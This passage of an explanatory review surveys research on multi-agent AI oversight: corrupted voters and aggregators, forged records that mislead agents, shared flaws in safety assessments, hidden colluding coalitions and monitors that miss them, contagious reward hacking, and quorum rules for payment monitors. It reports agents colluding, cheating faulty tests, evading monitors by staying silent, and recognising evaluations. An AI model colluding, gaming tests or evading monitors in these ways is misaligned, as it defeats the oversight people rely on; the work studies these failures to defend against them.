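| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 3 of 5 | 17.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4 of 5 | 9.4% | 35.9% |

Exchanging complete answers before voting helped much less. It scored 4.0 points higher than a plain vote when the majority was corrupted and 5.2 points lower when the minority was corrupted.

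*The Consensus Trap* also gives a condition for shared writing to work. Suppose each honest turn improves the shared reasoning by at least R on average, and each corrupted turn worsens it by at most D. If a share ρ of the models is corrupted, a full round improves the reasoning when

ρ < R / (R + D).

With three corrupted models out of five, a full round moves the odds towards the right answer only if 2R exceeds 3D, where R is the average shift towards the right answer from an honest turn and D is the average shift away from it from a corrupted turn. In a small test on 32 questions, R was 0.352 and D was 0.047 on a logarithmic scale, so the net gain over a full round was 2 × 0.352 − 3 × 0.047, or about 0.56.

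The main reason for caution is that the corrupted turns did very little harm. They came from ordinary models given a misleading hint, and these models tended to follow sound reasoning once it was written down. A model that wanted to deceive could read the same corrections and argue against them, which would make D much larger. It would also write part of all five answers, whereas in a plain vote it would control only its own. Results with more forceful hints were broadly similar but varied between models, and *The Consensus Trap* leaves adaptive attackers for future work.

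### Correcting a unanimous mistake

When every voter is wrong, as all nine of Kohli's judges were on 51 items, a vote can't correct the error, but a model that reads the voters' reasoning sometimes can. In *Beyond Consensus: Trace-Level Synthesis in Mixture of Agents*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) gave an aggregator the complete reasoning behind each answer. It recovered correct solutions even when all the agents agreed on a wrong one, and its helpful corrections consistently outnumbered its harmful ones. They attribute the recoveries to correct intermediate steps that the aggregator found in different lines of reasoning and combined.

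Their system created variety by rewording the question for a single model. Rewording didn't make the final answers any more independent, so it didn't help a majority vote, but it did give the aggregator different intermediate steps to use. A single model with reworded questions did better than groups of different models in science, mathematics and programming.

This is the strongest argument for using a model at the aggregation step, and other work supports it. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trained a small model to combine several attempts at a problem. This raised accuracy on AIME25, a mathematics competition, from 35% for a single attempt to 50%, and also beat majority voting. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes a system that wrote four solutions to a part of a physics olympiad problem, merged them in pairs and then merged the two results. The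 reasoning is that it is easier to spot the wrong one of two conflicting solutions than to judge one solution alone.

None of these tests included a deceptive model, and they used problems that the aggregator could work through itself, so it could check each step it read. An aggregator that is free to overrule a unanimous panel can also do so when the panel is right. Fadnavis and colleagues counted harmful corrections even though no one was trying to cause them.

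### Whether stronger models resist better

Recent tests suggest that what the aggregator can check matters more than how capable it is. In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), one of three agents gave wrong answers on purpose to general-knowledge and reasoning questions. Accuracy fell by 8.6 to 10 points in three older multi-agent systems and by 2.9 points in the new one, which learns whom each agent should listen to. These drops are far smaller than the 48 points in the reading test, probably because every agent could see the question and work out the answer. (The percentages are all multiples of one seventieth, so there may have been only 70 questions, in which case 2.9 points is two of them.)

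Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested the opposite extreme, where the aggregator can check nothing. An attacker misled one model, which then wrote the only report the aggregator received. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the original text. Five aggregators, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the wrong answer 94.7% to 98.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model, was wrong 96.0% of the time, so capability made almost no difference. Even a perfect reasoner would have had little reason to doubt the report, since no honest draft contradicted it. When the aggregators also received the original text, they made no errors in 780 trials.

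Wang and Mannby also compared how 18 models reacted to a forged document and to another model's unsupported claim. Claude Sonnet 5 changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 100% of trials with the forged document but 0% with the unsupported claim. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 99% and 1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the reverse, with 9% and 43%. Across all the models, those that resisted one kind of pressure tended to give way to the other. Stronger models may give more weight to evidence, which protects them against insistence but not against a convincing forgery. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, also found that resistance to one kind of attack often came with greater vulnerability to another.

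Access to accurate sources helps only if the model uses them. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one false article in an artificial collection of thousands of true ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it could run unlimited searches. People's accuracy on the same task fell from 98% to 93%.

### Giving the final model the original evidence

Much of the danger comes from what the drafts leave out. Wang and Mannby planted forged records in a store of files and had Claude Code answer questions from it. When Claude Opus 5 read one kind of forgery itself, it noticed in all 180 runs that the record lacked proper provenance, and it accepted the false claim once. When it relied on a summary by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it accepted the claim 75 times. Haiku mentioned the missing provenance in only 96 runs, and Opus was still misled in 21 of those. When a second copy of Opus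 read the files instead of Haiku, the first was never misled.

One remedy is to make the reader of the files quote the original record. In a smaller test, this cut wrong answers from 15 in 40 to 3. Warning the reader that the files might be unreliable cut them to 1, but the difference between the two remedies could easily be chance. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for the aggregation step, under which the system publishes a merged answer only if it can trace the answer to verifiable sources. Otherwise, the system reports where the models disagree and what evidence is missing.

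Access to the original files helps only if the model can recognise a forgery in them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, read the files directly and still accepted another kind of forged record in 172 of 180 runs.

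## One safety assessment drawn from many AI research results

An AI company that wants to know whether its next model is safe has to draw one conclusion from many experiments, some of which AI agents now run. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this conclusion could be badly wrong even if every experiment is sound and no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

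### How one model vouches for the next

In one plan, today's AI agents work with human researchers to align the next model, meaning to make it behave as its developers intend. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimated probability is high enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps assess its own successor. A mistake in one assessment can therefore affect all the later ones.

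Parts of this plan already exist. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models without human help to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as privacy violations. It improved the target benchmark scores for all ten without making the models less capable.

### Errors in results and errors in combining them

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two ways the assessment can go wrong. In an output-level failure, a single result is wrong. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who examines that experiment closely enough can find the mistake.

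In an aggregation-level failure, every result is correct up to its stated uncertainty, but whoever combines the results misjudges how those uncertainties overlap. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. Each paper may state this assumption openly. But if the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten is undermined at once, and anyone who counted them as ten separate reasons was far too confident. Checking the papers one by one won't reveal this error, because it was made when the results were combined.

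Claude's ten sets of improved scores carry a similar risk. Each improvement is real, but all ten are evidence of a safer model only if benchmark scores reflect behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

### Five tests with a shared flaw

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, and that a safe model always passes a certain kind of test while an unsafe model passes 10% of the time. One pass makes the odds 10 to 1 that the model is safe. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model passes five with probability 0.1⁵, so five passes make the odds 100,000 to 1.

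Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets an unsafe model pass all of them, perhaps because the model can tell when it is being tested. An unsafe model then passes all five slightly more than 5% of the time. After five passes, the odds that the model is safe are only about 20 to 1. That leaves a nearly 5% chance that it is unsafe, compared with 0.001% if the tests were independent.

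If s is the probability of a shared flaw and q is the chance that an unsafe model passes a test without the flaw, the odds after n passes are

1 / [s + (1 − s)qⁿ] to 1.

As n grows, the odds approach 1/s, however good the individual tests are. In both columns of the table, an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing any single test, which includes the effect of the possible flaw.

| Tests passed | Odds if independent | Odds with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
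|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 19.9 to 1 |
| 5 | 100,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 10 | 10 billion to 1 | 20 to 1 |

The third test already adds almost nothing, and a stricter rule can't help because the developer requires the model to pass every test. But a sixth test of a different kind, with the same 10% error rate and unaffected by the flaw, would raise the odds from 20:1 to 200:1.

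The answer now depends almost entirely on the 5% chance of a shared flaw, which none of the tests measured. Someone who put that chance at 0.1% would report odds of about 990 to 1 from the same five passes. Estimating it is usually a matter of judgement.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a real example of this aggregation step. It draws on four arguments to conclude that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that the company has not noticed. Two of the arguments, experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment, each support a judgement of "unlikely". The other two, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial and an examination of how the company trained these models, each support only "somewhat unlikely".

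Concluding "very unlikely" from these four verdicts is reasonable if each argument could fail without the others failing. But a model that recognises tests could undermine the alignment assessment, and also the good record of earlier models if that record rests partly on similar tests. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

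### Finding the overlap

Some overlaps are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but comparing every pair of results can still miss others. Suppose each of three tests passes an unsafe model half the time, and the third passes it exactly when the first two give the same result. Any two of these tests are independent, yet the model passes all three 25% of the time, twice as often as it would if all three were independent.

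The overlap can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training. If a new model learned to do this, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at the same moment.

Using fewer results would make the overlaps simpler, but if an agent chooses which papers to keep, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent write a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and the first agent's score would depend on how well the second did. People could then read everything the assessment relies on. However, this score rewards reproducing the original conclusions, including any that rest on a shared mistake.

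Engineers who write safety cases sometimes use Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another and calculate a probability from the map. These networks help only with the dependencies that someone has thought to include. Debate also handles dependencies poorly, because it usually breaks a claim into logical steps and offers no good way to combine uncertain results that depend on one another. Irving, who first proposed debate, makes this criticism with three co-authors.

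### Whether AI research overlaps more than human research

The main reason to expect more overlap is that copies of one agent have the same weights, the numbers a model learns during training. They also share training data, and if developers trained them with the same reward model, they inherit its biases. Agents produce more research than people do, so an assessment may cover far more results and contain more overlaps that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to start designing their own measures of alignment. A flaw in one of those measures would affect all the research that tries to improve scores on it.

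If developers train agents by rewarding work that human reviewers approve of, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers catch. The mistakes that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss, and a second reviewer may well miss them too.

An obvious objection is that human research has always had shared errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, despite a lack of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues use this example and include human reviewers' shared biases among the sources of overlap. Their paper presents an argument without experiments, and it doesn't measure how strongly errors overlap in human or AI research. The closest measurements come from the judge panels, where people's errors overlapped less than models' errors did, but those panels labelled sentences, which is very different from designing experiments.

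One of their points may favour AI research. They expect agents to make "alien" mistakes that no person would make, such as the revealing file name. Reviewers may find these hard to spot, but people and agents would then tend to go wrong in different places, so a mixture of human and AI research could be more reliable than the same amount of either alone. Developers could also tell agents to start from rival theories, which is probably easier than persuading human researchers to do so.

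The argument is stronger on what happens after a shared mistake. Physicists shared a mistaken belief in the aether until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon it. An overconfident assessment of a very capable model could lead a company to deploy something dangerous before anyone discovered the error. The same risk would exist if people did all the research. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, so they worry mainly about models that surpass human researchers.

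### A second reading of the same evidence

A company can also ask outsiders to draw their own conclusions from its evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in this way. Its reviews partly address whether AI is automating or speeding up AI research, which would leave less time to notice and correct dangers.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that argued there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and its summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it.

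Rereading that evidence showed that the argument was weak, and METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion as probably right because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in a private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

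A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

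The disagreement came from how each side summarised the evidence. A figure of 1.97 is below 2, but "not yet" omits how close it is. METR's further analysis showed how much the choice of method mattered. Brinsa reports that METR's main estimate from benchmark scores put progress at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. A second reader can therefore show how much a conclusion depends on the aggregation step, even if they cannot tell which version is right.

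### When both readers depend on the same evidence

A reviewer's value depends on how likely they are to notice a flaw that the first reader missed. In the five-test example, if a reviewer who would notice the shared flaw half the time reports finding nothing, the odds that the model is safe rise from 20:1 to 39:1. If the reviewer would notice it 90% of the time, the odds rise to about 190:1, nearly as much as a new kind of test would add. But a reviewer who sees only the test results, or who makes the same assumption as the test designers, may have no chance of noticing the flaw, in which case the odds stay at 20:1.

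For the November review, METR had unusually good access, including internal benchmark scores, metrics from training runs and interviews with staff. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This agreement makes a mistake in the reasoning less likely, but it does not independently confirm the benchmark scores, which could mislead both organisations.

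Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less to work with in their earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could question the report's arguments but could not discover evidence it left out. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which may share blind spots with the models under assessment.

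The public has even less to go on. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders can read METR's conclusion but can't check most of the evidence behind it, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the report at all, but urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

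Preparing for an outside review sometimes turns up new evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. While gathering transcripts for METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth case, from seven months earlier, which rereading the original 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed.

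Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. But this result depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of Claude, so a shared blind spot could have caused it to miss further cases.

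## A committee vote with a hidden coalition

In a committee of AI agents, some voters may be working together for the wrong outcome, and the aggregator may have no way to tell. To study this problem in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated thousands of committee meetings, some with a hidden coalition.

### How often the colluders voted together

In each meeting, three to eight copies of the model Qwen3-14B discuss a case in public for four rounds and then vote between two options, only one of which the evidence supports. In one case, a state must either fix security holes in its voting software before an election or accept the vendor's assurances. In 1,000 meetings, a hidden group received private instructions to steer the committee towards the unfair option without being noticed. The group ranged in size from one agent to all but one of the committee, and groups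 of two or more could also exchange private messages.

Every colluder voted for the unfair option in 412 of the 1,000 attempts. Mohsin and Rahman count these as successes, but the committee did not necessarily adopt the unfair option. In the voting-software case, two colluders voted for it and the two honest members voted against it, so the vote was tied. Mohsin and Rahman don't report how success varied with the coalition's share of the seats. In a second set of scenarios, where a board reviews flawed changes to software, 316 of 504 attempts (63%) succeeded.

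The private channel seems to have made little difference. In another 300 committee meetings, the selected agents had no channel, and each was told in its instructions that it was acting alone. All of them still voted for the unfair option in 43% of these meetings.

Many agents colluded even when they had a choice. In 900 further meetings, the instruction added that joining was the agent's own decision. By a loose standard, counting any agent that agreed in private or voted for the unfair option, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. Of those 1,802, only 674 both agreed in private and voted for the unfair option.

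### What the votes and the discussion reveal

A simple rule that flags any meeting in which someone voted for the unfair option detects successful collusion almost perfectly, but only after the vote. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is 0.990. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of collusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

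Even the score after the vote is misleading, because the rule works only when the researchers know which option is unfair and honest agents rarely choose it, as on this benchmark. In the software reviews, where honest boards also approved some flawed changes, the rule caught only 15% of collusion attempts when it was allowed to flag at most 1% of meetings without collusion.

Before the vote, a monitor without access to the agents' internal activations can see only the public discussion. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the unfair option in public. To estimate how much public positions reveal, Mohsin and Rahman labelled the position taken in every message and trained a classifier on the labels. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 5% of all attempts and none of the silent ones. The silent attempts mostly failed. Their figures imply that all the colluders voted for the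 unfair option in about 14% of silent attempts, compared with 78% of the others.

| Monitor | What it reads before the vote | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vote rule | Nothing yet | 0% |
| Classifier of positions | Which option each public message favours | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | Public discussion | 10% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Public messages | 20% |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | Public discussion | 25% |
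| Probe trained on free choices | Internal activations | 45% |
| Probe trained on instructed colluders | Internal activations | 86% |

Mohsin and Rahman treat the 5% as a ceiling for monitors that read the public record, but their own results don't support this. Three monitors that read the full wording did better, presumably because the wording contains clues that positions alone do not. The best still missed three quarters of the attempts.

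### Probes that detect the instruction

The 86% in the last row suggests a possible solution. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that probes could separate colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. But every colluder in its tests had been instructed to collude, and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction.

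Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the colluders' instruction but refused it. A probe trained by the earlier method couldn't tell these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). The probe that caught 86% of attempts could tell them apart, but the refusers' prompts also contained a note that they had declined. When the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the model's input, the probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe also flagged 59% of the meetings in which colluders received the instruction but never acted on it.

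Such a probe could still help an operator discover that an attacker has slipped an instruction to an agent, but it can't reliably show whether the agent will follow that instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe to detect the decision itself, using the meetings with a free choice, in which joiners and refusers had the same prompt. With the instruction removed, this probe distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. In a separate test on whole meetings, with the instruction present, it caught 19% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. An exploratory version with more varied training examples caught 45%. Its worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly in private.

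If one committee in 1,000 contains a coalition, this monitor would catch 45 of the 100 coalitions among 100,000 committees and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about 96% of its alarms would be false. Probes also require access to a model's activations, which a developer who rents a closed model doesn't have.

### What the aggregator can do

An aggregator that receives only votes and text therefore can't rely on finding the colluders and discarding their votes. A safer rule limits what an undetected coalition can do, for example by requiring more votes or by checking the claims behind them. An aggregator that can test whether the voting software has security holes doesn't need to identify the colluders.

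*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a check of this kind. Colluding agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable for meetings, and other agents believed it in 8 of 40 cases. When the agents could also see a record of the colleague's real availability, they believed the claim in none of 40 cases.

### Private channels between ordinary agents

In the same study, Nakamura and colleagues tested whether ordinary agents collude when given only the opportunity. For each of 19 models, they gave two agents in a team a private channel but no instruction to collude. With 11 of the models, the pair gained an advantage over its teammates compared with runs without the channel. The researchers conclude that most models have a propensity to collude.

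This is weak evidence. Any gain above zero counted, so chance alone would produce gains in about half of the models. A private channel also makes it easier for two agents to coordinate legitimately, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. In one of their examples, the pair agrees not to duplicate work. A judge found clearly more collusion in the messages in only 2 of the 19 models. Pairs instructed to maximise their joint reward gained an advantage in 15 models.

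### Cheating that spreads without a plan

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides much stronger evidence about uninstructed behaviour, from 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass, and was forbidden to tailor its code to the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. In teams, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

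The table combines several of these experiments, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Record contains a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record adds that an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An AI reviewer has judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

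Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, or they may learn a method that works from the teammate's code. Both probably contribute, since changing only the label changed how many agents copied the cheat, and many still copied it when the record marked it as rejected.

A majority vote over the submissions of agents that had seen an accepted cheat would have chosen the cheat. The result resembles a coalition, though nobody planned it. A decision step had produced the "accepted" label, so showing that label to the agents turned one false approval into many bad submissions. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests.

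In networks of 256 agents without labels, each agent saw the code of six neighbours. From one planted cheater, cheating spread to 11% of agents in the first round and 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Most of the experiments also used a single model and started with a planted cheat.

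Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up in time. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no one warned them, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two. But once the cheat was listed as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

### Drexler's argument

In 2022, Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, argued that designers can make collusion fragile even among superintelligent systems. The argument comes from an earlier report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, and Drexler restates it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. If it is right, people could get trustworthy answers from a group of systems without trusting any one of them. The argument depends on six conditions.

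| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of a defector | The plan survives | The plan fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Free between any pair | A few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, with little visible |
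| Common knowledge of these conditions | Yes | No |

Drexler thinks the conditions in the last column are practical because developers would want most of them anyway. For example, competing proposals improve answers and independent critics catch mistakes. Drexler also stresses that the argument doesn't assume any limit on the systems' intelligence.

The effect of a single refusal matters more than the number of agents. Suppose each of nine agents goes along with a plan 76% of the time, the rate at which agents joined in the free-choice meetings. If they decide independently, at least five go along 96% of the time, but all nine do so less than 9% of the time. Refusals would therefore rarely stop the plan under a majority vote, but they would usually stop it if any one agent could expose it with evidence that others can check. If all nine are copies that always decide alike, the plan goes ahead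 76% of the time under either arrangement.

Critics reply that systems much smarter than their designers will find a way to cooperate if cooperation leaves them all better off. They might do so without communicating, by predicting one another's choices. Two systems with unrelated goals can still both gain from a deal at people's expense. Only systems with exactly opposed goals would have nothing to trade, and nobody knows how to train goals that precisely. Some critics also object that systems built to catch one another's deceptions have to become good at reasoning about deception.

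Defenders answer that a system caught lying would probably be shut down, so joining a plot is risky if any of twenty other systems might reveal it. They also point out that many useful systems perform only limited tasks and may have no long-term goals to bargain over. One intermediate view is that large, diverse groups can be safe but that two superintelligent debaters would probably collude.

The objection is most convincing for systems that can predict one another well, such as copies of one model. Much of Drexler's argument therefore depends on diversity among the models, which developers may find hard to achieve because leading models from different companies already share many errors. The experiments with current models can't show what superintelligent systems would do, but they do support limiting communication, because agents copy one another even when they have no plan.

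### Removing the shared channel

Agents can't copy one another's work if they don't see it. In one of Vaid's tests, only 2 of 314 agents in teams of 7 or 256 cheated when the shared record was empty. But separation also blocks honest warnings, and it doesn't stop agents that have received the same instruction, which still succeeded 43% of the time without a channel.

A monitored channel may be better than no channel. Nakamura and colleagues had a model read the private messages and report any deals on the team's public board. This cut the coalition's average advantage from 3.8 to 0.4 points.

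### Voting before seeing other votes

Agents are more likely to follow the majority when they can see each other's votes. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), the first answer to receive a vote won on 54.1% of questions when earlier votes were hidden and 67.8% when agents could see them. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that four of six models tended to conform more when voting was public. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), AI agents moved towards their peers' answers more strongly than people did.

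A visible majority can persist after the agents that created it have left. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), each agent saw the current opinions of all the others. On one political question, adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 reversed the majority, and it stayed reversed after they left. On another, the group returned to its original view even after exposure to 225 stubborn agents.

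Hiding only the current votes may not be enough if agents remember earlier ones. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) describes an experiment in which twelve monitors, all copies of a small model, repeatedly judged a borderline security alert in pairs. No monitor saw its partner's current choice, but each remembered its last five encounters. When two of the twelve always dismissed the alert, the honest monitors dismissed it 61% of the time. This rose to 68% when five always dismissed it. The prompt rewarded matching the partner, which probably increased the effect.

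Keeping agents apart until they vote also means that a correct minority can't persuade the others. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model when discussion can rescue a group whose majority is wrong. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability c. If it does, it then adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability a. Agents that state their views may reconsider when they meet dissent, and γ measures how strongly this favours the correct answer. When only a few agents are right, their number changes each round by a factor of

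1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The correct view spreads if this factor is above 1, which requires c to be below γ/(γ + a). For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the correct view spreads only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

A committee could get both benefits by collecting sealed votes, letting the agents share evidence but not tallies, and then holding a second sealed vote. One result from Magistrali and Shani supports sharing reasons. On one alert, the attackers raised the honest monitors' dismissal rate by 21 percentage points when those monitors' reasons were hidden, but had almost no effect when the reasons were visible. In other tests, visible reasons delayed the attackers' success but did not reliably prevent it.

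### Different models and rewards for dissent

Using different models raises the chance that at least one will resist. When agents could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's trials, while most GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. But a developer can't assume that one company's models will always resist. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

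Encouraging dissent helps mainly when agents are hiding it. Mansuri and colleagues found that telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and made discussion more useful, while telling them to value cohesion did the opposite. But when agents were made to always state their private answers, only one of four models improved, because the other three already did so. Repeating instructions is also unreliable. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents playing group games drifted towards antisocial behaviour, and repeating the system prompt often made this worse.

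These studies tested instructions, not rewards. A reward for every objection would probably produce many unfounded ones, like those of the nitpicking critics in the debate experiments. A better scheme would pay R for an objection that proves right and charge L for one that proves wrong. An agent that cares only about this payment gains by objecting when it thinks the chance that the majority is wrong exceeds

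L / (R + L).

With R = 4 and L = 1, that chance is 20%. The scheme works only if someone eventually finds out who was right, which is often the hard part of oversight. It also won't deter a colluder that cares more about the outcome than the payment, but it gives any agent the coalition tries to recruit a reason to report the plan.

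## Payment approval by monitors that read different records

The facts about a payment usually exist in more than one place, so monitors that disagree can often find out who is right before any money leaves. A monitor can check the account number and amount against three independent sources: the supplier's invoice, the company's vendor record and the supplier's online portal. If each of three monitors reads a different source, a forged invoice reaches only one of them, whereas all three may approve the fraud if they all read that invoice. Accountants have long relied on this principle, for example when they match an invoice against the purchase order and the delivery receipt.

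To benefit from separate sources, the aggregation step has to consider which monitors approved. A plain vote count discards that information.

### Fail-prone sets

Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, studied data copied across several servers, some of which might return anything. Designers usually assumed a maximum number of faulty servers. Malkhi and Reiter instead used a list of fail-prone sets, which are groups of servers that could all be faulty at the same time. One set on the list must always contain every faulty server. Servers in the same building, under the same administrators or with the same software might form one set. The usual assumption is the special case in which the list contains every group of the maximum size.

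Someone who reads the data accepts a value only if the servers returning it are not all in one fail-prone set, so at least one of those servers must be working correctly. Under the equivalent rule for payments, a payment goes through only if the monitors approving it are not all in one fail-prone set. At least one of those monitors is then sound, so no fraud goes through if sound monitors never approve a fraud.

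The rule also has to let good payments through, which is possible only if no two fail-prone sets together contain every monitor. Suppose two such sets, A and B, did contain every monitor. If the monitors in A wrongly reject a good payment, only the monitors outside A approve it. Those monitors all belong to B, so they could also wrongly approve a fraudulent payment that every other monitor rejects. The verdicts would be the same in both cases, so any rule would get one of them wrong.

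The list can be based on attributes the participants share. *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (Senn and Cachin, 2025) arranges computers in a grid by attributes such as operating system and location. Each participant chooses the attribute it considers the best predictor of failure. It can then tolerate many failures among computers that share that attribute, plus a smaller number of other failures. The design keeps the participants' different choices compatible.

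### Three models and three records

Suppose a company has nine monitors, one for each pairing of three models with three sources. It wants the monitoring to withstand the failure of one model and one source at the same time. In this example, model A has failed and someone has forged the invoice, which is one of the sources.

| | Invoice | Vendor record | Portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | wrong | wrong | wrong |
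| Model B | wrong | right | right |
| Model C | wrong | right | right |

Five of the nine monitors are wrong. If the payment is fraudulent, they approve it and it passes by five votes to four. If the payment is good, they reject it and it gets only four approvals. The company would have to require at least six approvals to stop the fraud, but at most four to pass the good payment.

The set-based rule gets both cases right. The company's list contains nine fail-prone sets, one for each combination of a model and a source. All five monitors that approve the fraud belong to the set for model A and the invoice, so the rule rejects the payment. No set on the list contains all four sound monitors, because any one model accounts for at most two of them and any one source for at most one more. Their approvals are therefore enough to pass the good payment.

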